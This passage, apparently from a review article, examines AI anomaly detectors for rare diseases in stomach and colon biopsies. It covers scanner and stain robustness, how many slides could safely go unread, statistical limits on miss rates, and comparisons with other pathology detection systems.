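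*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes an openly available method with similar results. It trains models to produce similar vectors for matching pieces of tissue imaged with different stains and scanners. Six of seven models reached about 0.9 on the index, though these scores may be slightly too high because the researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. In a separate test, the models matched tissue across scanners and stains, including combinations absent from their training data that involved a GT450, the type of scanner used in Munich. When only the scanner differed, they found the right match more than 99% of the time.

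### What this implies for anomaly detectors

PathoROB did not test any of Dippel and colleagues' anomaly detectors, so applying its results to them is an inference. That inference is weakest for the best detector, the ResNet-18 with outlier exposure, because it does not use a foundation model. The Munich test is more direct evidence for that network.

The inference is stronger for the nearest-neighbour detector, which uses CTransPath. Kömen and colleagues included CTransPath in their 2024 experiments and found that distances between vectors depended more on the hospital than on the tissue. A tumour patch was about as far from tumour patches from another hospital as it was from normal patches from its own. Standardising colours with Reinhard's method, as the biopsy study did, weakened the hospital signature but did not remove it.

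As an invented example, suppose a detector's stored vectors all come from Berlin. A common patch lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest stored vectors and an anomalous patch at a distance of 2. The Munich signature then moves both patches by 3, at right angles to the difference in tissue, so the distances become √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 and √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.61. The anomalous patch still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to about 0.45. If a slightly different stain moves the common patch by 3.5 instead of 3, its distance becomes about 3.64 and it ranks above the anomalous patch.

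The patches that Grisi and colleagues found to be dominated by the hospital could have a disproportionate effect on anomaly detection. If the hospital's signature gives high scores to a tenth of the patches on a harmless slide, those patches alone determine the slide score. *HERO* (2026) notes that current robustness tests mostly score individual patches, and that tests on whole slides from several institutions are still missing. A high robustness index is therefore a reason to try a foundation model in a detector, but it does not replace a test like the one in Munich.

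Atlas 2, a foundation model from the company Aignostics and its hospital partners, is an obvious candidate. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) reports robustness indices of 0.94 on lymph nodes, 0.88 on TCGA slides and 0.96 on oesophageal tissue. Virchow2, the next most robust model tested, reached 0.80, 0.82 and 0.95. Several of Atlas 2's developers also helped create PathoROB, so an independent test would be useful.

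Atlas 2 was pretrained on 5.5 million slides from the Charité, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic. The Munich slides could therefore no longer serve as an outside test for a detector built on Atlas 2. The detector's developers would need slides from a hospital that contributed none to the pretraining.

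## How many biopsies could be cleared safely?

A detector saves pathologists work only if they can leave the cleared slides unread. On the Berlin slides, a threshold low enough to flag every anomaly would have cleared 36.2% of the common stomach slides, but only 4.21% of the common colon slides. The shares rise if a laboratory accepts some missed anomalies, as Dippel and colleagues report for three levels of sensitivity:

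| Sensitivity | Stomach, common slides cleared | Colon, common slides cleared | Colon, without two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.21% | 22.29% |
| 99% | 51.91% | 4.99% | 49.46% |
| 95% | 72.93% | 38.2% | 85.22% |

The last column leaves out the six colon slides with pseudomelanosis coli or intestinal spirochaetosis, which change the tissue too little for the detector to pick up.

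### Why the AUROC does not settle the question

A higher threshold clears more common slides but also more anomalous ones. The few anomalies with the lowest scores determine how quickly these misses increase, but they barely affect the AUROC.

To flag every anomaly, the detector must use a threshold no higher than the score of the lowest-scoring anomalous slide, so it can clear only the common slides that score below that slide. In the colon, the lowest-scoring anomaly scored higher than just 4.21% of the common slides, and the next-lowest scored higher than 4.99%, so accepting one miss would save almost no extra work.

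Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many slides they can clear safely. In a hypothetical example, detector A ranks each of 100 anomalous slides above the same 95% of the common slides. Detector B ranks 95 of the anomalous slides above every common slide and the other five below all of them. Both have an AUROC of 95%. Detector A can clear 95% of the common slides without missing an anomaly, but detector B can't clear any unless the laboratory accepts five misses, in which case it can clear them all.

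The Berlin results show the same pattern to a lesser degree. The AUROC was only 4 percentage points higher for the stomach than for the colon, but the share of common slides cleared at 100% sensitivity was more than eight times as large.

### A thousand biopsies

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 stomach biopsies with one slide each, and 100 of them are anomalous. The shares cleared probably apply only to the 900 slides with common findings, because the article's discussion refers to "biopsies with frequent findings". At 99% sensitivity, the detector clears about 467 of those and misses one anomaly. It flags the remaining 532, of which 99 are anomalous and 433 are false alarms.

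The pathologists therefore read 532 slides instead of 1,000. Nearly one in five of those slides is anomalous, compared with one in ten before. The same calculation gives much smaller savings for 1,000 colon biopsies, unless the laboratory accepts five missed anomalies:

| Organ and sensitivity | Common slides cleared | Anomalies missed | Slides flagged | Anomalies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
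| Stomach, 100% | 326 | 0 | 674 | 100 |
| Stomach, 99% | 467 | 1 | 532 | 99 |
| Stomach, 95% | 656 | 5 | 339 | 95 |
| Colon, 100% | 38 | 0 | 962 | 100 |
| Colon, 99% | 45 | 1 | 954 | 99 |
| Colon, 95% | 344 | 5 | 651 | 95 |

In the stomach, accepting one missed anomaly allows another 141 common slides to be cleared. Accepting four more misses clears a further 189, or about 47 per miss. In the colon, accepting the first miss clears only 7 more slides, and accepting the next four clears about 75 per miss. Whether a miss is acceptable depends on the disease. Missing a harmless xanthoma would matter far less than missing a carcinoma, but each counts as one anomaly in these figures.

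The result also depends on the mix of patients, which varies between hospitals. If half of the 1,000 stomach biopsies were anomalous, the 99% threshold would clear only about 260 common slides and miss five anomalies.

Many patients have more than one slide, which reduces the savings further. *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* (Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues, 2023) explains that doctors typically take one to five specimens during an examination of the colon, and that the pathologist covers them all in one report. The pathologist can skip a patient's case only if the detector clears every slide. With three common slides and a 49.46% chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing all three would be about 12% if the scores were independent. Slides from the same patient probably have similar scores, so the real figure should be higher, but it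 cannot exceed 49.46%.

### The "quarter to a third" claim

In LMU's press release, Klauschen says that AI can automatically diagnose normal findings and some of the diseases, which covers "around a quarter to a third of cases". At 100% sensitivity, 36.2% of common stomach slides could be cleared, slightly more than a third. For the colon, the share is 4.21%, and it rises to 22.29%, a little under a quarter, only when pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis are excluded.

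These are shares of the common slides. If 10% of biopsies are anomalous, the shares correspond to about 33% of all stomach biopsies and 20% of all colon biopsies. Without the exclusion, a laboratory with equal numbers of stomach and colon biopsies could clear about 18% of the total.

Dippel and colleagues justify leaving out pseudomelanosis because it has no clinical significance. For spirochaetosis, they argue that even trained pathologists usually need special stains. This reason is weaker, because the special stain usually only confirms what a pathologist has noticed on the standard one, and no one will order it for a slide that hasn't been read.

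A laboratory also cannot exclude these diseases from automated clearing in advance. The detector doesn't name what it finds, so it cannot set spirochaetosis slides aside for a pathologist. To clear 22.29% of the common colon slides, the laboratory would have to raise the threshold and accept that the detector will clear some patients with the infection.

The cleared shares also suggest which colon anomalies scored lowest. At the threshold that cleared 38.2% of the common slides, the detector missed about five anomalies. Without the six excluded slides, it missed only about one, even at a higher threshold that cleared 49.46%. At least four of the five misses were therefore probably pseudomelanosis or spirochaetosis.

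Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, which account for eight of the remaining 94 anomalous slides, seem to have scored somewhat higher. The threshold that cleared 85.22% of the common slides missed about five of the 94, so it must have flagged at least three of those eight. Both estimates are approximate because they treat the results as a single ranking, although the study used five cross-validation models.

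### Does 100% sensitivity mean no missed disease?

The researchers conclude that AI could already diagnose up to a third of biopsies with frequent findings "without the risk of missing any less frequent and potentially severe diseases". The evidence does not support such a strong claim, because they set the thresholds on the same slides they used to report the results.

Any detector, even one that gives random scores, can reach 100% sensitivity if researchers lower the threshold enough to flag the lowest-scoring anomaly. The informative result is therefore how many common slides the detector can still clear at that threshold.

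Suppose the laboratory then receives one more anomalous slide from the same mix of diseases. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking of anomalies, so there is a 1 in 101 chance that it scores below all the others and the detector misses it. Among 100 new anomalies, the detector would miss about one on average, and the chance of at least one miss would be 50%. By the same reasoning, the detector would miss about 2% of new anomalies at the threshold for 99% sensitivity and about 6% at the threshold for 95%.

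A better test would fix the threshold first and then apply it to new slides. Even a perfect result in such a test would leave some uncertainty. As with a single disease, a detector that misses a share m of all anomalies flags all n in the test with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

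(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When m is small, ln(1 − m) is approximately −m, and therefore

m ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a detector that misses none of 100 anomalous slides could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3%. A laboratory with 1,000 anomalous stomach biopsies a year could therefore miss up to about 30 of them. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the detector would have to flag about 3,000 anomalous slides without a miss. If 10% of biopsies are anomalous, that would take about 30,000 biopsies.

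Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, where the smaller numbers give a higher limit. In the Charité cohort, the limit would be about 5% for the 60 malignant stomach slides and about 9% for the 31 malignant colon slides. All these limits assume that future anomalies resemble the ones in the test, so they do not cover a disease that was absent from it.

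The Welsh evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* set its thresholds in advance, using 150 separate cases. It tested a supervised classifier from Ibex, a company that employs several of the study's authors. The classifier flagged all 40 cancers among 848 new cases, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 91.2%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 8.8%. The rule of three gives a slightly smaller upper limit of 7.5% because it allows for error in only one direction.

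Pathologists in Wales re-examined a case only if the AI and the original report disagreed. If both had overlooked a cancer, the study would have counted the case as a correct negative result. A study of automatic clearing would also need pathologists to re-examine a sample of the cleared slides, since nobody would otherwise read them.

### A cleared slide still needs a diagnosis

A low anomaly score means only that the slide resembles common findings, some of which, such as bacterial gastritis, need treatment. Others, such as low-grade adenomas, may require another colonoscopy after removal. The laboratory therefore cannot report every cleared slide as normal.

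In the Charité cohort, only 230 of the 961 common stomach slides show normal tissue. If the 467 cleared slides in the example had the same mix, about 112 would be normal and 355 would show some form of gastritis, including about 55 with bacterial gastritis. Normal slides may well score lower than inflamed ones. More of the cleared slides would then be normal, but some would still need a more specific diagnosis.

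Dippel and colleagues propose combining the anomaly detector with a supervised classifier that diagnoses the common findings. The detector would first send uncommon diseases to a pathologist, so the classifier would mostly receive slides whose correct diagnosis is among its options. If the classifier were wrong on 2% of the 467 cleared slides, it would produce about nine wrong reports, compared with one missed anomaly. Some of those errors might be minor, such as confusing two kinds of gastritis, but others could leave an infection untreated.

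The classifier could also pass slides to a pathologist when its confidence was low, though this would reduce the savings. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis* describes a system by Gehrung and colleagues that does this for Barrett's oesophagus, using cells collected with a swallowed sponge. It sorts samples into eight categories based on the finding and the model's confidence. Five could be fully automated, and pathologists would review the other three.

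Another option is to clear only normal slides, so each cleared slide already has its diagnosis. IGUANA, the screening tool whose errors Evans and colleagues examined, does this for colon biopsies. It represents the glands on a slide as a network and uses 25 features of their shape, nuclei and arrangement to classify the slide as normal or abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.98 on slides from the hospital trust that supplied its development data and averaged 0.97 on three outside datasets. But IGUANA was trained on labelled abnormal slides, so its results do not show whether a detector can work without them.

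The number of biopsies that could be automated also depends on how common the easy diagnoses are. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* estimates that a system that recognises normal tissue and coeliac disease might automate about 80% of duodenal diagnoses. This estimate is based on how often each diagnosis occurs, not on a test of an AI system. On the same basis, the maximum for the stomach and colon biopsies would be about 90%, far more than the Berlin detector could clear.

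### Reordering the queue

Instead of clearing slides, a laboratory could use the scores to decide which ones to read first. Pathologists would still read every slide, so a low score would delay a diagnosis but would not by itself prevent it. This would save no reading time, but patients with serious diseases could get their results sooner.

The AUROC is more useful for this purpose. With an AUROC of 95.04%, an average anomalous stomach slide would have about 45 of the 900 common slides ahead of it, compared with 450 in a random queue. Counting the other anomalies, the average position out of 1,000 would be about 95th for a stomach anomaly and 131st for a colon anomaly. But the lowest-scoring colon anomaly would be about 962nd, so a patient with a subtle disease could wait longer than in an ordinary queue.

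Mayall and colleagues tested reordering the queue in an English hospital during two periods with a backlog of colon biopsies. They used a supervised classifier to order odd-numbered cases and kept even-numbered cases in the usual queue. The average time from scan to report fell from 5 days 20 hours to 2 days 17 hours for adenomas and cancers, and from 5 days 23 hours to 3 days 5 hours for inflammation. Cases with normal tissue did not take significantly longer.

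The classifier caught 94.92% of the cases it was meant to prioritise. Missing one in 20 would be a serious problem if nobody read the cleared slides, but here the missed cases stayed in the normal queue. Mayall and colleagues note that the method does not reduce the overall workload and helps only when there is a backlog. Their classifier also had no category for lymphoma or amyloid, so adding an anomaly detector could help.

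The Welsh study only simulated reordering the queue. Six of the 40 cancers were in the routine pathway, where the median wait was up to 26 working days, and the AI would have moved all six to the front on the first day. How much sooner those patients would have received their results depends on whether pathologists had time to read the slides that day.

### Checking slides after the pathologist

A laboratory could also run the detector after a pathologist has read the slide, and have someone look again if the report gives a common finding but the anomaly score is high. Each false alarm would add work, but the detector's misses would not make the original diagnosis worse unless pathologists read less carefully because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

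In Wales, the AI found eight lesions that the original reports had missed: one stomach cancer and seven cases of intestinal metaplasia. It also raised false alarms in 39 of the 848 cases. Pathologists would have to recheck roughly 47 cases to find the eight lesions, or about six per lesion.

The Berlin detector would need a higher threshold for catching anomalies that pathologists overlooked than for clearing slides. Suppose pathologists overlook two of the 100 anomalies in 1,000 stomach biopsies. At 95% sensitivity, they would have to reread about 244 common slides to look for those two. If a higher threshold flagged only 2% of the common slides, they would have to reread 18. Even if the detector then found only one of the two anomalies, that patient would get a diagnosis that the pathologist had missed.

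In a simulation reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader for some mammograms would have reduced the workload by 44% and missed one more cancer than routine reading by two people. Adding an AI check to the usual process found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%. A person still read every mammogram at least once in the simulation, so the 44% saving is not evidence that a laboratory could safely leave biopsies unread.

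## How do other methods catch diseases missing from their training data?

Several other research groups have built detectors for abnormal tissue missing from the training data. Most of these detectors, like the Berlin ones, score how far an image departs from familiar tissue. They differ mainly in what developers must supply. Some need only normal slides, while others also need a list of medical terms or labelled examples of some diseases. Another approach is to train a classifier on so many labelled cancers that it may also recognise a cancer that was rare or absent in training.

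### Twenty-three detectors on the same images

In October 2025, Cui and colleagues published a test of 23 anomaly detectors on the same images. They trained the detectors only on normal images. The real tissue came from colon biopsies of 16 patients with Crohn's disease and 53 healthy people, from mouse kidneys, and from lymph nodes with and without breast cancer metastases. They also used normal tissue overlaid with artificial patterns, and photographs of damaged hazelnuts and tiles, which are a standard test for factory inspection.

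Methods that model the distribution of normal vectors did best, with an average AUROC of 69.2%. The nearest-neighbour detector in the biopsy study belongs to this family. Distillation methods averaged 60.0%. They train a "student" network to reproduce a pretrained network's vectors for normal images and use the difference between the two networks' vectors as the anomaly score. Methods that rebuild the image averaged 56.4%, not far above chance. Nearest neighbours also did much better than reconstruction on the Berlin slides, so reconstruction's poor result there was probably not due only to the simple autoencoder.

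None of the 23 methods was outlier exposure, so the benchmark does not show whether auxiliary slides would have helped. Cui and colleagues also used default settings for every method, and some might do better with tuning.

No method did best on every dataset. For the lymph nodes, Cui and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a detector can find most of the abnormal patches with few false alarms. Random scores would give about 0.17, because 17% of the test patches contain tumour. DFKDE reached 0.90 and PatchCore only 0.30, although both belong to the family of methods with the best average.

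The results also depended on when training stopped. A network changes with every pass through the training data, and developers usually keep the version that does best on a validation set. Without abnormal images, they can't measure how well each version detects disease. ReContrast, a distillation method, scored 0.87 on the lymph nodes when Cui and colleagues used abnormal images to choose the version. When they chose the version with the lowest loss on normal images, ReContrast scored 0.14, worse than chance. PANDA, the fine-tuning method that Dippel and colleagues adapted, scored about 0.80 either way. A hospital with no examples of a disease could therefore expect PANDA, but not ReContrast, to come close to its published result.

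The colon images support the idea that a wider view helps with inflammation. The average AUROC across the methods was 64.0% for small patches, about a quarter of a millimetre across, and 76.7% for patches more than three times as wide. For the mouse kidneys, the smaller patches worked better (65.0% against 61.1%), probably because the signs of disease there are finer.

The definition of normal can greatly affect how well a method detects abnormal images. In an experiment with artificial patterns, the average AUROC was 79.2% when densely packed circles were normal and sparse ones abnormal. With the labels swapped on the same images, it fell to 55.1%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the dense pattern was more regular and therefore easier to learn. By the same logic, the Berlin task is harder than one in which only healthy tissue counts as common, because its common findings also include several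 kinds of gastritis and polyp.

### Adding medical terms

Pathologists can describe what a disease looks like even if they have no slides of it. *Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ano-NAViLa, a detector that uses such descriptions. It uses CONCH, a vision-language model pretrained on 1.17 million captioned pathology images. CONCH converts images and phrases into vectors, and an image's vector should lie close to the vector of a phrase that describes it.

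For lymph nodes, the team compiled 92 terms for normal tissue and 48 for abnormal tissue, which a pathologist checked. The software measures how similar a patch is to each term and gives more weight to the more similar terms. A small network then combines the patch's vector with the normal terms to produce one vector, h_N, and with the abnormal terms to produce another, h_A. Song and colleagues trained only this network, using only normal slides. Training moves the h_N vectors of different patches closer together, does the same for the h_A vectors, and pushes the two groups apart.

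The software then averages each group over normal patches to get two reference vectors, c_N and c_A. The anomaly score of a new patch is

score = [1 − cos(h_N, c_N)] + [1 − cos(h_A, c_A)]

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A normal patch with similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 gets a score of 0.15. A tumour patch with similarities of 0.60 and 0.50 gets 0.90. The tumour should be far from c_A as well as c_N, because c_A represents how *normal* tissue relates to the abnormal terms.

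Song and colleagues trained the detector on 643 normal slides of lymph nodes from stomach cancer surgery or similar procedures, and tested it on 58 normal slides and 57 with metastases. Using the highest patch score as the slide score gave a slide AUROC of 99.67%, which means the detector ranked only about 11 of the 3,306 possible pairs of a normal and a metastatic slide in the wrong order. Averaging the top 1% of patch scores instead gave 98.94%. Some older methods came close, the closest within about 1 percentage point, so these slides were fairly easy to tell apart.

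The breast lymph nodes in Camelyon16, a public dataset, were a harder test because the detector had not been trained on them. When each slide was scored by its highest-scoring patch, Ano-NAViLa's AUROC was 14 to 38 percentage points higher than those of the seven other methods. Its AUROC was 98.58% for metastases at least 2 mm across, though only 22 slides had metastases that large.

One of the seven was AnomalyCLIP, which builds on CLIP, a general vision-language model from 2021. The general models of 2026 are far more capable, so AnomalyCLIP's lower score is weak evidence of how well they would do.

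These tests cover only one kind of anomaly, cancer that has spread to a lymph node. A version for stomach and colon biopsies would need new lists of terms for dozens of diseases. Using terms could be an advantage for subtle diseases, since a pathologist could add "thickened collagen band" without finding any slides of collagenous colitis. But this would help only if CONCH had learned to connect the phrase with the faint pink band in the image.

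### Measuring the distance to known classes

The Berlin detectors treat all the frequent findings as a single group. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead treats each familiar kind of tissue as its own class. The system examines mouse livers for damage from experimental drugs. It can name the kinds of damage it was trained on and flag others as unknown.

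Two members of the team had worked on a simpler liver detector, described in *Learning image representations for anomaly detection* (2022). It learned only from healthy tissue, could not use examples of damage to improve, and classified tissue only as healthy or anomalous. Graf and colleagues used outlines of healthy liver and eight kinds of change, including inflammation, scarring and fat droplets. To test the system on unfamiliar tissue, they left out apoptosis (the death of single cells) and artefacts.

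For each pixel, a fine-tuned image model produces a vector h and predicts a class. The system then measures how far h is from the average vector μ of that class, using the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ

Here h and μ are rows of numbers, and ᵀ turns a row into a column. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within the known classes and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that are common within those classes and more weight to rare ones.

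Suppose a vector has only two numbers, the size of the cell and the size of its nucleus. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because larger cells usually have larger nuclei. A cell with both sizes 1 above average has D² ≈ 1.1, so its distance from the average is about 1.05. A cell whose size is 1 below average and whose nucleus is 1 above average has D² = 10, so its distance is about 3.2. The ordinary distance is 1.4 for both cells, so it can't be used to detect that a large nucleus is unusual in a small cell.

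The system flags a pixel as unknown if its distance exceeds a threshold. With one threshold for all classes, it wrongly flagged 28.08% of the pixels showing known kinds of damage, since some kinds vary much more than healthy liver. Graf and colleagues reduced this to 3.64% by giving each class its own threshold, but this also raised the share of pixels from the left-out categories that were mislabeled as a known kind of damage from 0.69% to 10.51%. The system would still alert a pathologist to those pixels, but with the wrong label.

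The new system labeled only 0.11% of the pixels from the left-out categories as healthy. A baseline that relied on the classifier's highest probability labeled about 30% of them as healthy, another sign that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to unfamiliar tissue. Averaged over the known and left-out kinds of abnormality, the new system missed 0.16% of pixels, and it raised a false alarm on 0.35% of healthy pixels.

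Artefacts make up about 85% of the pixels in the left-out categories, so the combined figure mostly reflects performance on folds and blurs, which are easier to recognise than dying cells. On a slide with 100 million healthy pixels, a false alarm rate of 0.35% means 350,000 flagged pixels. A pathologist who checked the false alarms on six slides from untreated mice found that most were at the tissue's edge or smaller than a nucleus, so software could filter out many of them.

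The system also flagged some healthy liver cells as unknown because they contained little glycogen, a stored sugar, unlike most of the healthy tissue used in training. Graf and colleagues do not consider this an error, since the cells did differ from the training data, but it would be a false alarm for a hospital looking for disease.

A similar system for biopsies could treat each of the ten frequent findings as its own class, which would suit such varied findings better than a single centre. But pathologists would have to outline examples of each finding, whereas the Berlin method needs only a diagnosis for each common slide.

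### Rebuilding vectors instead of images

*PatchLens*, the Duke thesis by Tianyang Li, also uses reconstruction, but it rebuilds vectors rather than pixels. A foundation model, UNI2-h, converts each patch into a vector. Li trained an encoder to compress these vectors while removing clues to which slide a patch came from, and trained a separate decoder for each disease category to rebuild the vectors. A decoder should rebuild a patch's vector more easily if it was trained on similar tissue.

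The system compares each decoder's error with the errors on a separate set of slides and expresses it as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average. Stouffer's method combines k such scores into one:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

Three z-scores of 1.5 give a combined score of about 2.6, so several moderately unusual errors can add up to a strong signal. The formula assumes the z-scores are independent, but decoders that process the same patch probably make related errors, so a combined score of 2.6 may be less unusual than it appears.

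Li used 2,039 gastrointestinal slides in eight categories, from normal tissue to diseases of different severity. PatchLens did about as well as supervised classifiers and highlighted cancer and intestinal metaplasia. Of these systems, it examines the tissue most similar to that examined by the Berlin detectors. But its decoders learned from slides of the disease categories, so its results are evidence that it can locate diseases in its training data, but not that it can find diseases missing from that data.

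### Classifiers trained on many cancers

Because cancers of different organs often look alike, a classifier trained on enough of them might recognise a rare cancer without many examples of it. Vorontsov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Virchow, a foundation model for pathology. They trained one cancer detector for many organs on Virchow's vectors, and it reached an AUROC of 95% across nine common and seven rare cancers.

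In *Subspecialty-Specific Foundation Model for Intelligent Gastrointestinal Pathology*, Zhu, Ling and colleagues (2025) pretrained their model, Digepath, on 353 million images from 210,043 slides of gastrointestinal diseases. Their screening system for early cancer had an average sensitivity of 99.70% and a specificity of 89.30% at nine medical centres.

At a similar sensitivity, the Berlin detector cleared only about half of the common stomach slides and 5% of the common colon slides. However, it had to find ulcers, colitis and worm infections as well as cancer. If a cancer screening system clears a slide with collagenous colitis, that counts as correct because the slide shows no cancer.

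The Charité cohort shows how much this matters. Imagine a perfect cancer detector that gives every malignant slide a score of 1 and every other slide a score of 0. Of the 100 anomalous colon slides, 31 are malignant and would rank above every common slide. The other 69 would tie with the common slides, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC:

0.31 × 100% + 0.69 × 50% = 65.5%

For the stomach, with 60 malignant slides, a perfect cancer detector would have an AUROC of 80%. The Berlin detector's AUROC was higher than a perfect cancer detector's for both organs, so it must also detect some non-cancerous disease. But a hospital that mainly wanted to avoid missing cancer might be better off with a good cancer classifier.

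### Was the Berlin detector the first of its kind?

In LMU's press release, Müller says that no other published AI tool can reliably detect such a broad range of rarer stomach and colon diseases. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* claims that no other published tool had detected cancers of all kinds without training on them.

Virchow is not a counterexample to this, because its cancer detector was trained on slides labelled as cancer. Its seven rare cancers are rare in the population but may still have been in the training data. It also detects only cancer, though in many more organs.

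However, anomaly detectors had found individual cancers before 2024. Cui and colleagues cite a 2021 study that trained a detector on normal lymph node tissue and tested it on breast cancer metastases, and a 2023 study that used anomaly detection to outline colorectal tumours. The Berlin study's main advance was that it covered 24 malignant diagnoses across two organs in a single evaluation.

"All kinds" is still too broad, because the study tested only cancers found in the stomach and colon. "Without training on them" also needs a qualification, because the auxiliary slides probably included some of the same cancers in other organs.

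Ano-NAViLa, whose own network was trained only on normal tissue, has since detected metastases, so the Berlin detector is no longer unusual in finding cancer this way. But the lymph node tests cover a far narrower range of diseases than the Berlin detector's tests.

### Dysplasia is harder to detect than cancer

In the Technical University of Munich's test on Barrett's oesophagus, early changes were harder for classifiers to recognise than cancer, even with labelled examples. In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology*, Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026) used 19 foundation models to sort slides into normal tissue, Barrett's oesophagus without dysplasia, Barrett's with dysplasia, and cancer. They then combined the five models whose results best matched the pathologists'.

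The combined system recognised 83.8% of the slides of Barrett's without dysplasia and 63.1% of the cancers, but only 51.9% of the slides with dysplasia. A separate version that only classified slides as cancer or not cancer found 73.1% of the cancers. Maier points out that these results may be slightly too high, because the team chose the five models using the same data it used to test the combination.

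Some of the errors would matter less if the system were used only to flag slides. According to Maier, it classified about a fifth of the dysplasia slides as cancer, which would still bring them to a pathologist's attention. Counting these, it would have flagged about 72% of the dysplasia slides. It labelled about a quarter as Barrett's without dysplasia, and those patients could wait too long for their next examination.

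Newer foundation models made only a modest difference. The best single model for the four categories, Virchow, had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 88.2% for CTransPath, which the Berlin nearest-neighbour detector uses. A network pretrained on photographs reached 81.1%. Replacing CTransPath with a newer model might improve the nearest-neighbour detector a little, but is unlikely to solve the problem of detecting subtle diseases.

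A shortage of examples explains part of the difficulty with dysplasia. Kazemi and colleagues had only 145 slides with dysplasia, about 4% of the total. *Multi-institutional grading of Barrett's esophagus dysplasia without stain normalization* (Khosravi, Jagtap and colleagues, 2026) used 441 such slides to train its system, and pathologists had outlined the relevant areas on many of them. The system flagged 80 of 82 slides with dysplasia (98%) and correctly cleared 39 of 48 without it (81%). Both slides it missed showed low-grade dysplasia, the milder form and the one pathologists disagree about most.

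Hundreds of labelled slides can make a subtle change much easier to detect. Collecting that many is possible for dysplasia, which is fairly common in specialist centres, but not for a disease when a hospital has only one or two slides of it.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

It is tempting to conclude that Ano-NAViLa, with 99.67%, is better than the Berlin detector, with 95.04%. But the systems had different tasks, and most of the scores measure different things:

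| System | What developers supply | Reason for a flag | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin detector | Frequent findings and slides of other organs | Looks more like the other organs | 55 stomach and colon diseases | Slide AUROC 95.04% and 91.01% |
| Ano-NAViLa | Normal slides and 140 terms | Relates to the terms unlike normal tissue | Metastases in lymph nodes | Slide AUROC 99.67% |
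| Mouse liver system | Outlines of healthy tissue and eight kinds of damage | Known damage, or far from the predicted class | Dying cells and artefacts left out of training | 0.11% of their pixels passed as healthy |
| PatchLens | Slides in eight categories | Large reconstruction errors | Gastrointestinal diseases | Similar to supervised classifiers |
| Virchow's cancer detector | Slides labelled for cancer | Looks like cancer | 16 kinds of cancer | AUROC 95% |
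| Digepath's screening system | Slides labelled for cancer | Looks like cancer | Early gastrointestinal cancer | Sensitivity 99.70%, specificity 89.30% |

The choice of slides can greatly change a method's score. STFPM, a distillation method, was the closest competitor to Ano-NAViLa on the stomach lymph nodes, with an AUROC within 7 percentage points of Ano-NAViLa's. In the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, STFPM scored at most 0.27 on breast lymph nodes, where chance was 0.17. It appears to be a good detector in the first test and nearly useless in the second, although the scores can't be compared directly because the tests used different training slides and different measures.

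How hard an anomaly is to detect depends as much on the common slides as on the anomalous ones. A metastasis stands out in a normal lymph node because cells of that kind don't belong there. In the stomach, a detector has to distinguish lymphoma from gastritis, and both fill the tissue with immune cells.

Slide results and pixel results cannot be converted into each other without knowing how the errors are distributed. A system can classify 99.65% of healthy pixels correctly and still raise a false alarm on every healthy slide if each slide has a few wrongly flagged pixels.

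Finally, some measures depend on how common the disease is. In the test by Khosravi and colleagues, 63% of all slides had dysplasia, as did 80 of the 89 flagged slides (90%). In the cohort of Kazemi and colleagues, only about 8% of the Barrett's slides have dysplasia. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 31% of the slides flagged in that cohort would have dysplasia.

### What a shared test would need

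To compare these approaches fairly, researchers would have to test them on the same biopsies, with the same slides available for training. These training slides should include gastritis and benign polyps as well as healthy tissue. The researchers should keep the test diagnoses secret so that developers can't use them to decide when to stop training or where to set the threshold.

The test would also need many slides of each disease, which are hard to collect when the diseases are rare. Organisers could use a common disease as a stand-in. For example, they could remove every slide of ulcerative colitis from the training data, test the detectors on 300 of them, then repeat this with another disease. By the rule of three, a detector that flagged all 300 would probably miss no more than 1% of such cases. Comparing the detectors with a supervised classifier trained with the removed slides could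 show how much worse they perform without those examples.

A disease left out of the training slides may still be in the foundation model's pretraining data. Developers would therefore have to disclose which diseases and hospitals the pretraining data covered, and the test should include slides from hospitals that contributed none of that data. Testing on those slides would also reveal any reliance on hospital-specific features of the kind PathoROB measures.

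Studies should list results by disease, so that a missed form of colitis is not obscured by good results on many easily detected cancers. They should also report the share of common slides that each detector clears at a threshold fixed in advance, when anomalies are as rare as in routine work.

RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus on endoscopy images, had some of these features, including a hidden test set with a realistic share of cancers. RARE26's *RARE25 Challenge Results* reports that most top teams detected cancer well, but even strong models raised too many false alarms when cancer was uncommon. The best entries combined several models with large-scale pretraining.

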